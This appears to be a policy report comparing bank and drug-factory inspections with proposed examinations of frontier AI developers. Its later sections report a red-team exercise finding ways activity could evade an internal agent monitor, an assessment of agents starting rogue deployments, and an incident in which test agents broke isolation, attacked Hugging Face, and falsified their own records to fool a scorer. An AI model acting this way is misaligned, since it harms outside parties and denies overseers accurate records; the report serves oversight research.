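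Bad loans at inspected banks rose by about 3.6 percent and provisions (money set aside for expected losses) by 3.8 percent, but only in the first quarter after the inspection. Lending fell by about 2.3 percent and recovered after seven quarters. Banks cut lending only to struggling borrowers and lent more to healthy firms. Board members at inspected banks were also more likely to leave, and the banks hired more people to monitor risk.

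The argument that inspections were random has some gaps. The ranking formula is secret, and Passalacqua and colleagues had no ranks for the eligible banks that were not inspected. Supervisors also added about seven banks a year by hand, sometimes after a whistleblower's tip. Still, the inspected and uninspected banks looked alike beforehand, and the results held when the researchers compared only banks inspected in different months. The study is the best available evidence that inspections themselves cause banks to admit losses.

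Portuguese supervisors selected the country's eight largest banking groups for inspections in 2012 and 2013, during its international bailout. The inspections used 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors, who could also question borrowers directly. Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues (2020), in *On-site inspecting zombie lending*, studied whether inspected banks would stop lending to "zombie" firms, defined here as those that owed more than they owned.

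Bonfim and colleagues combined three comparisons: inspected and uninspected banks lending to the same firm, zombie and healthy firms borrowing from the same bank, and the periods before and after the inspection. Inspected banks became 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie, a drop of between a quarter and a half from the usual rate. In the abstract of the later journal version, Bonfim and colleagues give the fall as 20 percent.

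Choosing banks by size avoids the problem of choosing weak ones, but it means the inspected banks were larger than the uninspected ones. Size is an unlikely explanation for the result, however, because the result was stronger when the researchers compared only the smallest inspected banks with the largest uninspected ones. The 2012 inspection covered construction, real estate and closely connected businesses, and banks at first changed their lending only in those sectors. They changed it in the other sectors after the 2013 inspection covered those too. So a narrow inspection may improve only the part of a bank that inspectors look at.

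The 2013 inspection was also less independent. Independent auditors had carried out the 2012 inspection, but in 2013 each group's own external auditor did the work, under guidelines from the central bank and an independent auditor. Zombie lending fell after both inspections, which suggests that a firm's usual auditor can do useful work under close direction. The inspections covered different sectors, however, so comparing them can't establish which auditors were stricter.

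### Whether the examiner has to be there

Jo and colleagues compared on-site and off-site work directly by following 81 large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024. The ECB inspected the commercial property lending of 22 of them on site and put 15 others through a targeted review, which supervisors did mostly off site. The other 44 had neither. The study measured each bank's coverage ratio, which is the money set aside for losses on commercial property loans (provisions) as a percentage of the bank's non-performing loans of that kind.

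After an on-site inspection, the ratio was on average 12 to 15 percentage points higher than if the bank had followed the comparison group. The estimate peaked at about 20 points after six quarters, but from the tenth quarter it was smaller and no longer statistically significant. After a targeted review, the ratio rose by at most about 12 points, and the effect disappeared after two quarters. The average effect of the reviews over the whole period was close to zero.

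The inspections also led to much tougher orders, which weakens this as evidence for being there in person. The ECB imposed an average of 13.5 corrective measures on each inspected bank and 5.1 on each reviewed bank. It classed about 60 percent of the measures after inspections as high or very high severity, compared with 28 percent after reviews. More of the measures after inspections also dealt directly with how the bank recorded losses. Banks might have responded the same way to equally tough orders from supervisors who stayed in Frankfurt.

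The coverage ratio at inspected banks was already 9 points higher in the quarter when fieldwork began, before supervisors sent the final letter with its binding measures. Jo and colleagues say that some banks start fixing problems right after the kick-off meeting. Remote inspections also have a kick-off meeting, so these banks may have been responding to the prospect of a thorough search. Jo and colleagues caution that supervisors chose the banks according to risk, and they describe their results as associations, not proven effects.

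None of these studies isolates the effect of physical presence. The Italian inspections combined surprise, full access to files and emails, the power to order corrections, and inspectors in the building. A proper test would give two similar teams the same files and powers, then send one to the bank and keep the other off site.

The pandemic was an imperfect version of this test. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve stopped most regular examinations of banks with less than $100 billion in assets, and when it resumed them in June, examiners worked off site. The ECB also postponed inspections and later ran many of them remotely. Examiners could easily review files remotely because banks already kept most loan records electronically, but observing staff at work and having unplanned conversations were harder to replace. Governments were also guaranteeing loans and letting borrowers delay payments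 during this period, so it is hard to tell whether a change in reported losses came from remote examination or from the emergency measures.

Recent reforms have had more to do with the burden on banks than with whether examiners work on site or off site. In October 2025, the OCC announced that from January 2026 it would drop the fixed examination requirements that its policies, rather than the law, imposed on community banks. In principles published in November 2025, the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork that don't affect those risks. It also planned to cut the supervision staff at its Board in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. The ECB has been phasing in narrower risk assessments and faster decisions in its annual review of each bank, and planned to complete the reform in the 2026 cycle.

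### What an AI regulator can use

The loan-file review adapts well to AI developers. A bank sorts its loans into good and bad, and an examiner checks the sorting. A developer might sort the alerts from its monitoring of internal AI agents into harmless and serious. An examiner could draw 300 random alerts that staff had closed as harmless and judge each one again. If 30 turned out to be serious, the developer's error rate for closed alerts would be roughly 7 to 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The examiner could then ask the staff who closed those 30 alerts why they had judged them harmless.

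The ECB's working rules would also be easy to apply to AI developers. An examiner needs a room where the developer's staff can't read her notes, and read-only access to logs so that she can search them without telling staff what she is looking for. The developer's own computers may still record her searches, a problem the European Commission can address by using its power to have logging disabled. Italian bank inspection teams usually had three inspectors from Rome and two from the local office, and the team leader couldn't be local. The local inspectors knew the borrowers, and the outsiders made it harder for the bank to win the team over. An AI agency could similarly pair examiners who know a developer's systems with others who have never worked with the company.

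Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite banking as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They expect on-site work to give evaluators a better sense of the organization, faster contact with staff and safer access to sensitive systems. These benefits are plausible, but the banking studies can't confirm them, because examiners' presence on site always came with wider access or stronger powers. A regulator that has to choose should probably secure the right to see the files and order corrections before it spends much on stationing examiners on site.

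The biggest difference is that AI developers have no equivalent of the standard accounts that banks file. Developers publish test results, but they choose many of the tests and settings, and two companies may count an incident differently. Bank accounts also have to balance, so a loan missing from the register creates a mismatch with the ledger. Deleting a log of an AI agent's actions may not create a mismatch in any total, so an examiner would have to look for a separate record, such as the cloud provider's bill for the computing time the agent used.

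Off-site models also have to be fitted to past failures. Cole and Gunther wrote that a model needs 50 to 100 of them, and they already worried about the future of such models when only 43 American banks failed in 1993 and 11 in 1994. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and their serious incidents have been too few and too varied to fit a similar model. For now, an AI regulator would have to set the scope of its examinations by judgment.

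Examination findings would probably also become outdated faster for AI developers than for banks. A rating based on a bank's accounts was no longer more useful than fresh data after about two quarters, while a developer can release a new model or change its safeguards within weeks. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A regulator without the staff for that could require a quarterly return covering, for example, computing use, the number of internal agents, the alerts they triggered and how staff resolved those alerts. It would first have to define each item and then send examiners to check the figures against the developer's own records.

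## Drug factory inspections

Checking a developer's quarterly return against its own logs only helps if the developer has not falsified the logs. Drug inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades, because a factory's own staff write the records meant to show that its medicines are safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its inspectors compare those records with what they see in the factory, and they increasingly visit foreign factories unannounced.

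### Powers and choice of plants

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA its power to inspect. It allows an inspector who shows credentials and hands over a written notice to enter a factory at reasonable times and inspect it within reasonable limits. In a plant that makes medicines, the inspector may look at any records, processes and equipment that bear on whether the company has broken the law, but may not demand financial data, prices, most sales figures or most personnel files.

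A paragraph from December 2022 specifies wider access for the FDA at sites that carried out studies for a drug application. The FDA may copy records there, use the computer systems that hold them, and inspect the equipment and procedures that produced them.

*Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three main types of inspection. Before approving a drug, the FDA may visit the plant to check that the data in the application are authentic and that the plant can make the product properly. Surveillance inspections cover plants whose drugs are already on sale. For-cause inspections follow up on a specific concern, such as a series of complaints.

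The FDA uses a risk model to rank plants for surveillance inspections, based on factors including past violations, the time since the last inspection and the dangers of the drugs made there. The agency then works down the list as far as its staffing allows. In fiscal year 2019, it had about 4,200 plants in its catalog and carried out about 1,700 inspections of all types.

### From the front gate to the final classification

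FDA inspectors usually arrive at an American plant unannounced for a surveillance visit, show their credentials and hand over Form 482, the notice of inspection. They don't issue that form abroad unless the plant is a US military facility, according to *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, a presentation by a senior FDA inspection official (Sweeney, 2025). The FDA can't force its way into a factory in another country, so it relies on the manufacturer's wish to keep selling to the United States.

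Inspectors like to walk through the plant early, before staff can tidy up. They may follow a drug from the raw-materials store through production and packaging to the laboratory that tests it. They check cleaning logs against the machines and watch workers fill in batch records, which document how the plant made each lot of medicine. If an operator writes down the 11:00 temperature at 9:30, an inspector standing beside him can see that the entry is false, but it would look normal on a scanned copy sent to Washington.

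Inspectors can also check laboratory instruments, whose software usually stores a file for every test and often logs deletions. Suppose an analyst tests a sample three times and reports only the third result, which passed. The official report contains one test, but the instrument has three files, or one file and a log of two deletions. Inspectors therefore ask to see the instrument's list of tests and deletions before they read the report.

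Inspectors can also take samples of the drug for the FDA's laboratories, and must leave a receipt. Before leaving, they give the company a written list of the problems they saw, on Form 483. These forms are common, and IBTimes India counted 101 of them from 111 inspections in India in 2013. The company can reply with its explanations and planned repairs, while the inspectors write a longer report with the supporting evidence.

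The FDA then reviews the findings and puts the inspection in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means that inspectors found no significant deficiencies. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found some, but the FDA will leave the company to fix them. "Official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough for the agency to act, for example through a public warning letter or a block on imports. Outsiders can see only part of this, and according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, they have to file freedom-of-information requests to get most of the Form 483s that foreign companies receive.

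### The torn records at Waluj

In March 2013, FDA inspectors visited a Wockhardt drug plant at Waluj in western India. In a warning letter that July, the FDA wrote that the inspectors had found unofficial records torn in half in a waste area. In these records, which covered about 75 batches of injectable medicine, workers had noted defects such as black particles and glass in the vials. Some batches exceeded the company's own limit for defects, but their official records left out these results and listed the batches as meeting the limit.

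The journalist Katherine Eban describes the discovery in *Bottle of Lies* (2019). An inspector noticed a worker hurrying down a corridor with a bag of waste paper and followed him. If Wockhardt had sent its official records to the FDA instead of being inspected, a reviewer would have seen only batches that had passed. The reviewer couldn't have requested the torn records, because she would have had no reason to think they existed.

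Finding them also took luck, and nobody knows how many bags of waste paper inspectors have missed, so a clean inspection doesn't prove that a plant's records are genuine. Wockhardt was not an isolated case. The Made in America Movement's *Medicines Made in India Set Off Safety Worries*, a reprinted 2014 news report, recounts that Ranbaxy, one of India's biggest drugmakers, pleaded guilty to felony charges and paid a $500 million fine after repeatedly lying to the FDA.

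More recently, National Law Review's *At the Half* (2026) reports that the FDA found a foreign testing laboratory had systematically destroyed analytical records and backdated documents. Drug companies hired the laboratory to check products before release, so its false records could affect medicines from factories that had done nothing wrong. An AI regulator that relies on outside testing firms would face the same risk and would need the power to inspect those firms too.

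### Delay and refusal

Refusing to let FDA inspectors in is a crime under the Act. The FDA can also ask a court for a warrant, though it seldom needs one. Fleder, then head of consumer litigation at the Justice Department, reported that the agency requested warrants in only 12 of more than 20,000 inspections in fiscal year 1988.

Since 2012, the law has also treated a drug as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if the owner of the plant that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection or refuses entry. The FDA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drug. Examples of obstruction in its guidance include leaving inspectors in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the documents they need, and stopping all production during the visit without a reasonable explanation.

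A drug maker can obstruct the FDA by refusing to provide records, even when no inspector visits. The FDA may request records before an inspection or instead of one, and it used this power heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic. RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* covers warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that had refused such requests.

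For a foreign plant, the main threat is an import alert, which lets border officials hold its products without examining each shipment. An alert can last a long time. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) reports that Sun Pharmaceutical's plant at Halol, in Gujarat, India, was still under an alert after a June 2025 inspection received the most serious classification. The alert blocked most of the plant's shipments to the United States. The FDA has sometimes exempted particular medicines from import bans to prevent shortages, so a company that makes a scarce drug has some protection from the agency's strongest penalty.

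### Whether warning changes the findings

Foreign plants have traditionally received much more notice than American ones, up to 12 weeks according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out that no law requires this. According to Sweeney, the FDA gives notice because inspectors need visas, transport and translators, and a wasted trip is expensive. The FDA also wants the right records and people to be there when it arrives.

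Twelve weeks' notice of an inspection gives a drug plant enough time to repaint, coach its staff and rewrite months of batch records. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants, arguing that these would help expose companies that falsify records. It added that inspectors had found serious deficiencies at foreign plants more than twice as often as at American ones, even though the foreign plants had been warned of the inspections.

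EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge* summarizes a study of about 177,000 inspection outcomes from 2014 to 2024, which found a smaller gap between foreign and American plants. Inspectors found objectionable conditions, including minor ones, in 61.9 percent of foreign inspections and 49.3 percent of American ones. The study's lead author runs a company that sells regulatory intelligence. The press release suggests that surprise visits would reveal even more problems abroad. They might, but comparing countries can't establish this, because the foreign plants may simply be worse.

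To measure the effect of advance notice, the FDA has to compare announced and unannounced inspections in the same country. In 2014 it began inspecting Indian plants with little or no notice. Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in the most serious class rose by almost 60 percent under this program, which the agency ended in 2015. Such an increase would raise a rate of 10 percent to about 16 percent. But the program had no proper comparison group, and the FDA may have changed which plants it inspected or which inspectors it sent at the same time.

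A second pilot, which started in India and China in March 2022, has a better design. The FDA plans about 250 unannounced inspections, with at most 72 hours' notice and sometimes less than an hour's, and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. It will compare the violations, costs and practical problems in the two groups. GAO reports that the FDA had started 142 of these inspections by May 2024, 110 of them unannounced. The travel risks were manageable. In the first phase in India, inspectors found one plant out of business and another not ready, and both times they went to a different plant the next day.

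Unannounced visits in the pilot have required more staff, however, because the FDA decided for safety reasons to send two inspectors on each instead of the usual one. In October 2025, Sweeney said the pilot was about 61 percent complete and the evaluation was still in progress. The final result may be inconclusive. If the true rates of serious findings were 10 percent in announced inspections and 16 percent in unannounced ones, 250 inspections of each kind would give only about an even chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

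Meanwhile, the FDA has gone ahead with the expansion. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise* that the agency's India office made 47 percent of its 139 inspections without notice in fiscal year 2025, and 87 percent of its 76 inspections in fiscal year 2026 up to the time of writing. That is about 65 unannounced inspections in each period, so the share rose because the office made far fewer announced ones. In China, the share rose from 19 percent of 192 inspections to 61 percent of 114, and the number of unannounced inspections nearly doubled, from about 36 to 70.

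Miller and Zeta don't say what the inspectors found. Rediff's counts for all drug plant inspections in India give some idea, though they cover calendar years and combine announced and unannounced visits.

| Class | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | 158 (56%) | 109 (51%) |
| Voluntary action indicated | 106 (37%) | 92 (43%) |
| Official action indicated | 20 (7%) | 11 (5%) |
| All inspections | 284 | 212 |

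The share of inspections that found some deficiency rose from 44 to 49 percent, but the share that found serious ones fell. An analyst quoted by Rediff thought earlier enforcement had weeded out the weaker plants. But Financial Express' *US FDA scrutiny threatens growth prospects of Indian drugmakers* cites figures from the ratings agency India Ratings that put the serious share at 11 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in the agency's latest report. The two sources disagree even about 2024, so they must be counting different things. Neither separates surprise visits from announced ones.

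The case for surprise inspections therefore depends mostly on incidents like the one at Waluj and on the fact that forging records takes time. Those are good reasons to use them, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many more violations they uncover than announced inspections do.

### Too few inspectors, and familiar ones

Surprise visits also use the same staff as routine ones. The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2019. GAO counted 4,743 plants subject to inspection in January 2024, so at that pace the average plant would be inspected about once every four and a half years. The pandemic left a backlog of plants that inspectors had never visited or hadn't visited in five years, and that backlog still affected which sites the FDA chose to inspect in 2024.

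The FDA's main difficulty is keeping inspectors. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 inspectors into its general pool of about 230 positions and lost 105. The vacancy rate in that pool rose from 9 to 16 percent, and in June 2024 seven of the nine inspector positions in its China office were empty. GAO lists constant travel, pay, poor training and workload among the causes. GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026) adds that a new inspector may take two to three years to train fully, so the agency can't quickly replace an experienced one.

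A study led by the economist Emily Cuddy found that drug plants complied less well the longer they had gone without an inspection (Eglovitch, 2023). The FDA is now trying one-day assessments so that it can visit more sites. It had completed about 46 by late April across its food, drug and research programs, but it doesn't use them for higher-risk plants (FDA, 2026).

A small inspectorate may also send the same people back to the same plants. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) found that medical-device recalls became more likely when the same FDA inspector kept returning to a plant. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found that auditors of working conditions reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Improvements after the earlier visit could explain fewer violations, but not more recalls. Neither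 study assigned inspectors at random or covered drug plants, so they support rotating inspectors but don't establish how often to rotate them.

Dependence on the plant can weaken an inspection even when the inspector is new. Inspectors abroad have generally relied on the plant for translation, so an employee's answer that could hurt the company may reach them through an interpreter the company chose. The FDA has designed a pilot in China to test independent interpreters, but in May 2024 it didn't expect to start the pilot before the next fiscal year. In its May 2025 announcement, the agency also promised clearer rules for refusing hotels and taxis from the companies it inspects. At an AI developer, an engineer who writes database searches for the examiner could play the interpreter's role, which is another reason to give the examiner her own read-only access.

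### What AI examiners can borrow

Examining original records is the easiest practice to copy. An examiner could pick one number from a developer's safety report, such as a 2 percent rate of harmful answers, and trace it back to the computers that produced it. The job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks, normally keeps its own list of runs. If the report describes one run of the test and the scheduler lists five, the examiner can ask what happened in the other four. The other runs matter because a model with a 50 percent chance of passing a test will pass at least once in five tries about 97 percent of the time.

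The developer's closest equivalent to the torn batch records would be engineers' notebooks and chat messages, where people write down results before anyone decides how to present them. Examiners should also watch people work. An examiner who sat for an hour with the employee who reviews alerts from AI agents might see her close most of them unread, even though the log would show several hundred completed reviews.

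Unannounced inspections need more adaptation. A drug plant takes days or weeks to rewrite months of paper records, but an administrator at an AI developer can delete a log within minutes of the examiners' arrival. The agency therefore needs a safeguard in place before it arrives, such as requiring developers to send it a hash of each day's logs. The hashes would expose later changes and deletions without revealing the logs' contents.

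Unannounced checks would work better for things that are hard to rearrange quickly or that the examiner can check immediately. These include which version of the model is serving customers, whether its safeguards are on, and whether staff follow the written procedure. Some of these checks don't need a visit, since an agency with a standing connection to the model can send test prompts at any hour. Interviews with senior researchers are better by appointment because, as the FDA reasons, the right people have to be there.

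Security staff at a frontier developer also have good reason to turn away strangers who say they are from the government. The agency should agree with the company in advance on how guards will confirm an examiner's identity, and give it a list of cleared examiners without revealing when any of them will come. The agency will need clear legal authority for surprise visits as well, since a provider could contest one even under the European Commission's access rules.

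Treating obstruction as a violation would probably change developers' behavior the most. If the only penalty is a fine, a company has a reason to hide evidence that it expects to be more damaging than the fine. Drug law deals with this by making the product illegal to sell until the company cooperates. A similar AI rule could bar a developer from offering a model while it withholds logs or test results that an examiner has lawfully requested. Such a rule would not fit a voluntary scheme like Britain's.

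The rule would have to define obstruction in advance, as the FDA's guidance does. Obstruction should include shortening the retention period for logs after a request arrives and routing the examiner's prompts to a different model, but not a server failure that the company reports promptly and can document. Regulators would also face a problem like the FDA's with scarce medicines, because hospitals and businesses may depend on a model that regulators want to suspend. An agency could start by stopping sales to new customers or blocking the developer's next release, which would put pressure on the company without cutting off existing users.

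## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have so far worked inside frontier AI developers by invitation. They saw what the company agreed to show them and could not punish obstruction. Their work is still the best evidence of what an on-site examination of a frontier developer can find, and of how much the developer can influence the examination.

Most of these people came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behavior. METR had usually worked remotely. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without guardrails. OpenAI also updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR could therefore test the model thoroughly, but its information about the company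 came largely from what OpenAI chose to write down.

### Anthropic's monitoring system

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance institute GovAI, describe the exercise as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

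The tester found a flaw in how the system labelled the agents' activity. Someone could exploit it to give activity the wrong label, which would make the monitor much less likely to check it. A separate bug left some activity unmonitored, and the monitor itself was easy to fool. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing a model through an ordinary API would not have found it, because the flaw was in the company's monitoring and not in the model. But Anthropic could perhaps have given a remote evaluator the same access as an employee who works from home, so the exercise is better evidence for the value of deep access than for the value of being on site.

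The exercise was also small, with one person testing part of one system. Even a monitor that catches everything is of little use if nobody reads its alerts, and Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account doesn't mention any check of what staff do after the monitor raises one.

### Four companies in one report

These findings are part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. The study covered 16 February to 16 March and looked at each company as a whole, so it didn't depend on the release of a new model.

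Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

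METR assessed the evidence in terms of means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected that limitation to weaken substantially within months. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR also noted that the companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked their own computing use. An examiner who hopes to find gaps in the logs by comparing them with computing records should check early that good computing records exist.

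The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any participant could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether any companies besides the four named ones started. METR also acknowledges it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A regulator may need those comparisons to decide which developer to examine first.

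### The questions OpenAI agreed to

METR's second embedded assessment followed a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of text as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

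Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for it to answer. The table gives the questions and the main findings from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

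| Agreed question | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with an instruction to use only the specified flaw |
| What happened, and in what order? | The main message board started on 8 July, the attack took off on 11 July, and many agents stopped early on 12 July |
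| What reasoning did the agents write down? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but expected it to help the group cheat on the test |
| Did they take steps to conceal their actions? | They worked extensively on altering their own records to fool the test's automated scorer; evidence of deceiving people was weaker |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in large joint projects with coordinators who assigned work |
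| Did the test itself contribute? | Some tasks were impossible by accident, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these |

Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed the day before for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, which was about the test itself. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

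OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. In a conference presentation, the company said that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either of these. They answered the questions they were given, but a regulator would probably have started with some of the questions OpenAI excluded, because those bear on whether the incident could happen again.

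### Two days that became six

The investigators planned to stay for two days. They arrived on the evening of 29 July and received about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent, along with about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

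OpenAI had selected all of the roughly 285 transcripts. The investigators told the company that they couldn't draw confident conclusions without knowing how it had chosen them. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data, but offered to continue with what they had if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue because assembling the broader set would take much longer, and invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August.

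On that second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. This is a sensible way to begin an internal investigation, but it can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. The investigators' own check then suggested that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check, got a similar result and invited them back again.

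For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI selected them with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board during the incident. An examiner can check a rule like this much more easily than a company's judgment about which records matter.

The wider set changed the findings by revealing two facts that a report written after the planned two days would have missed. On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts, which bears directly on the question about concealment. They also learned that a word they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work.

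It's harder to say how much being on site contributed. METR had already received raw chains of thought from OpenAI over an API, so OpenAI could perhaps have shared the transcripts remotely too. On site, the investigators spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask them how they had put the data together. METR says the researchers were forthcoming and that OpenAI's willingness to share more data greatly improved the report. But this cooperation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. If the company had refused to invite them back, the investigators could only have published their doubts, whereas the European Commission could demand the data and set a deadline.

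### Checking completeness with 100 messages

The investigators could measure how much was missing because they had two records of the same events, the message board and the agents' transcripts. Agents wrote every message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts should show each one being written. A message that no transcript showed an agent writing would be a sign that the transcripts were incomplete.

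They first tried this on the second visit, with the set of about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the author of only three of the 15, or 20 percent. Because the sample was so small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share ran from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and found the authors of 25 percent of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, the company estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent.

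On the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 messages, this time to test the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. They found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, they found the agent that had probably written the message, directly or through a script, but not the action itself. They couldn't trace the last message to any agent.

The investigators could count 99 of the 100 messages when estimating whether the right agents were in the set, which gives a range of about 95 to nearly 100 percent. For how much of the activity they could read, they had to use the 93 exact matches, which gives about 86 to 97 percent. METR's own estimates were "well over 95%" and "a bit over 90%", respectively. The first is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, but still plausible. Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because technical resets had erased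 some and partly because some transcripts ended too early.

The check could only find gaps in activity that had left a message on that board. Agents also communicated in other places, though METR's scans suggested that only a small minority of the relevant messages were sent there. OpenAI supplied both records, so a deletion from both would have gone unnoticed. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but couldn't rule it out.

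A regulator could use the same method with other pairs of records. If a developer hands over its logs of internal agents, an examiner could sample 100 changes that agents made to the company's code and look for each one in the logs. She should choose the sample herself, from a record that a different team keeps.

### Limits on access and analysis

The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant nobody outside the company could test how the model would behave in a slightly different situation. An agency could require the developer to preserve such a model and allow supervised tests in a sealed-off environment.

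The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. For example, the transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover them all within the available time and computing budget. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the date or received a dated reply from a website. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions so they could check their method. Most estimates were accurate to within minutes, but a few could have been hours off.

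The biggest practical problem was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A regulator would need a similar budget or have to accept the same kind of help from the company it was examining.

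GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that a careful human researcher probably wouldn't have made. While preparing one chart, it missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In another case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

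GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They tried to check its work by hand, which was difficult because it had produced more than a thousand pages. They ran 12 searches of the full set for particular kinds of behavior, but had little time to read the results of three. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

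An agency could reduce its dependence on the company by running an openly available model on the premises and comparing its analysis with that of the company's model. The open model might be less capable, but it would be less likely to make all the same mistakes. The agency should also set aside enough staff time to read a random sample of transcripts without AI help.

### Records that the agents had altered

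The AI agents under investigation at OpenAI had falsified some of the records themselves, whereas drug inspectors look for falsification by staff. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set, an agent had made part of the record differ from what really happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler changes and found none, but a good enough forgery might not show up in a transcript.

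According to their written reasoning, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer they expected to read their transcripts. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The motive makes little difference to an examiner, because a record altered to fool software can also mislead a person. OpenAI said it had given the investigators unredacted transcripts, and they saw no evidence to the contrary. But even an honest company can hand over false records if its agents can change them. Examiners should therefore ask for logs kept on a system the agents can't reach, and find out whether any agent had gained administrator rights during the period in question.

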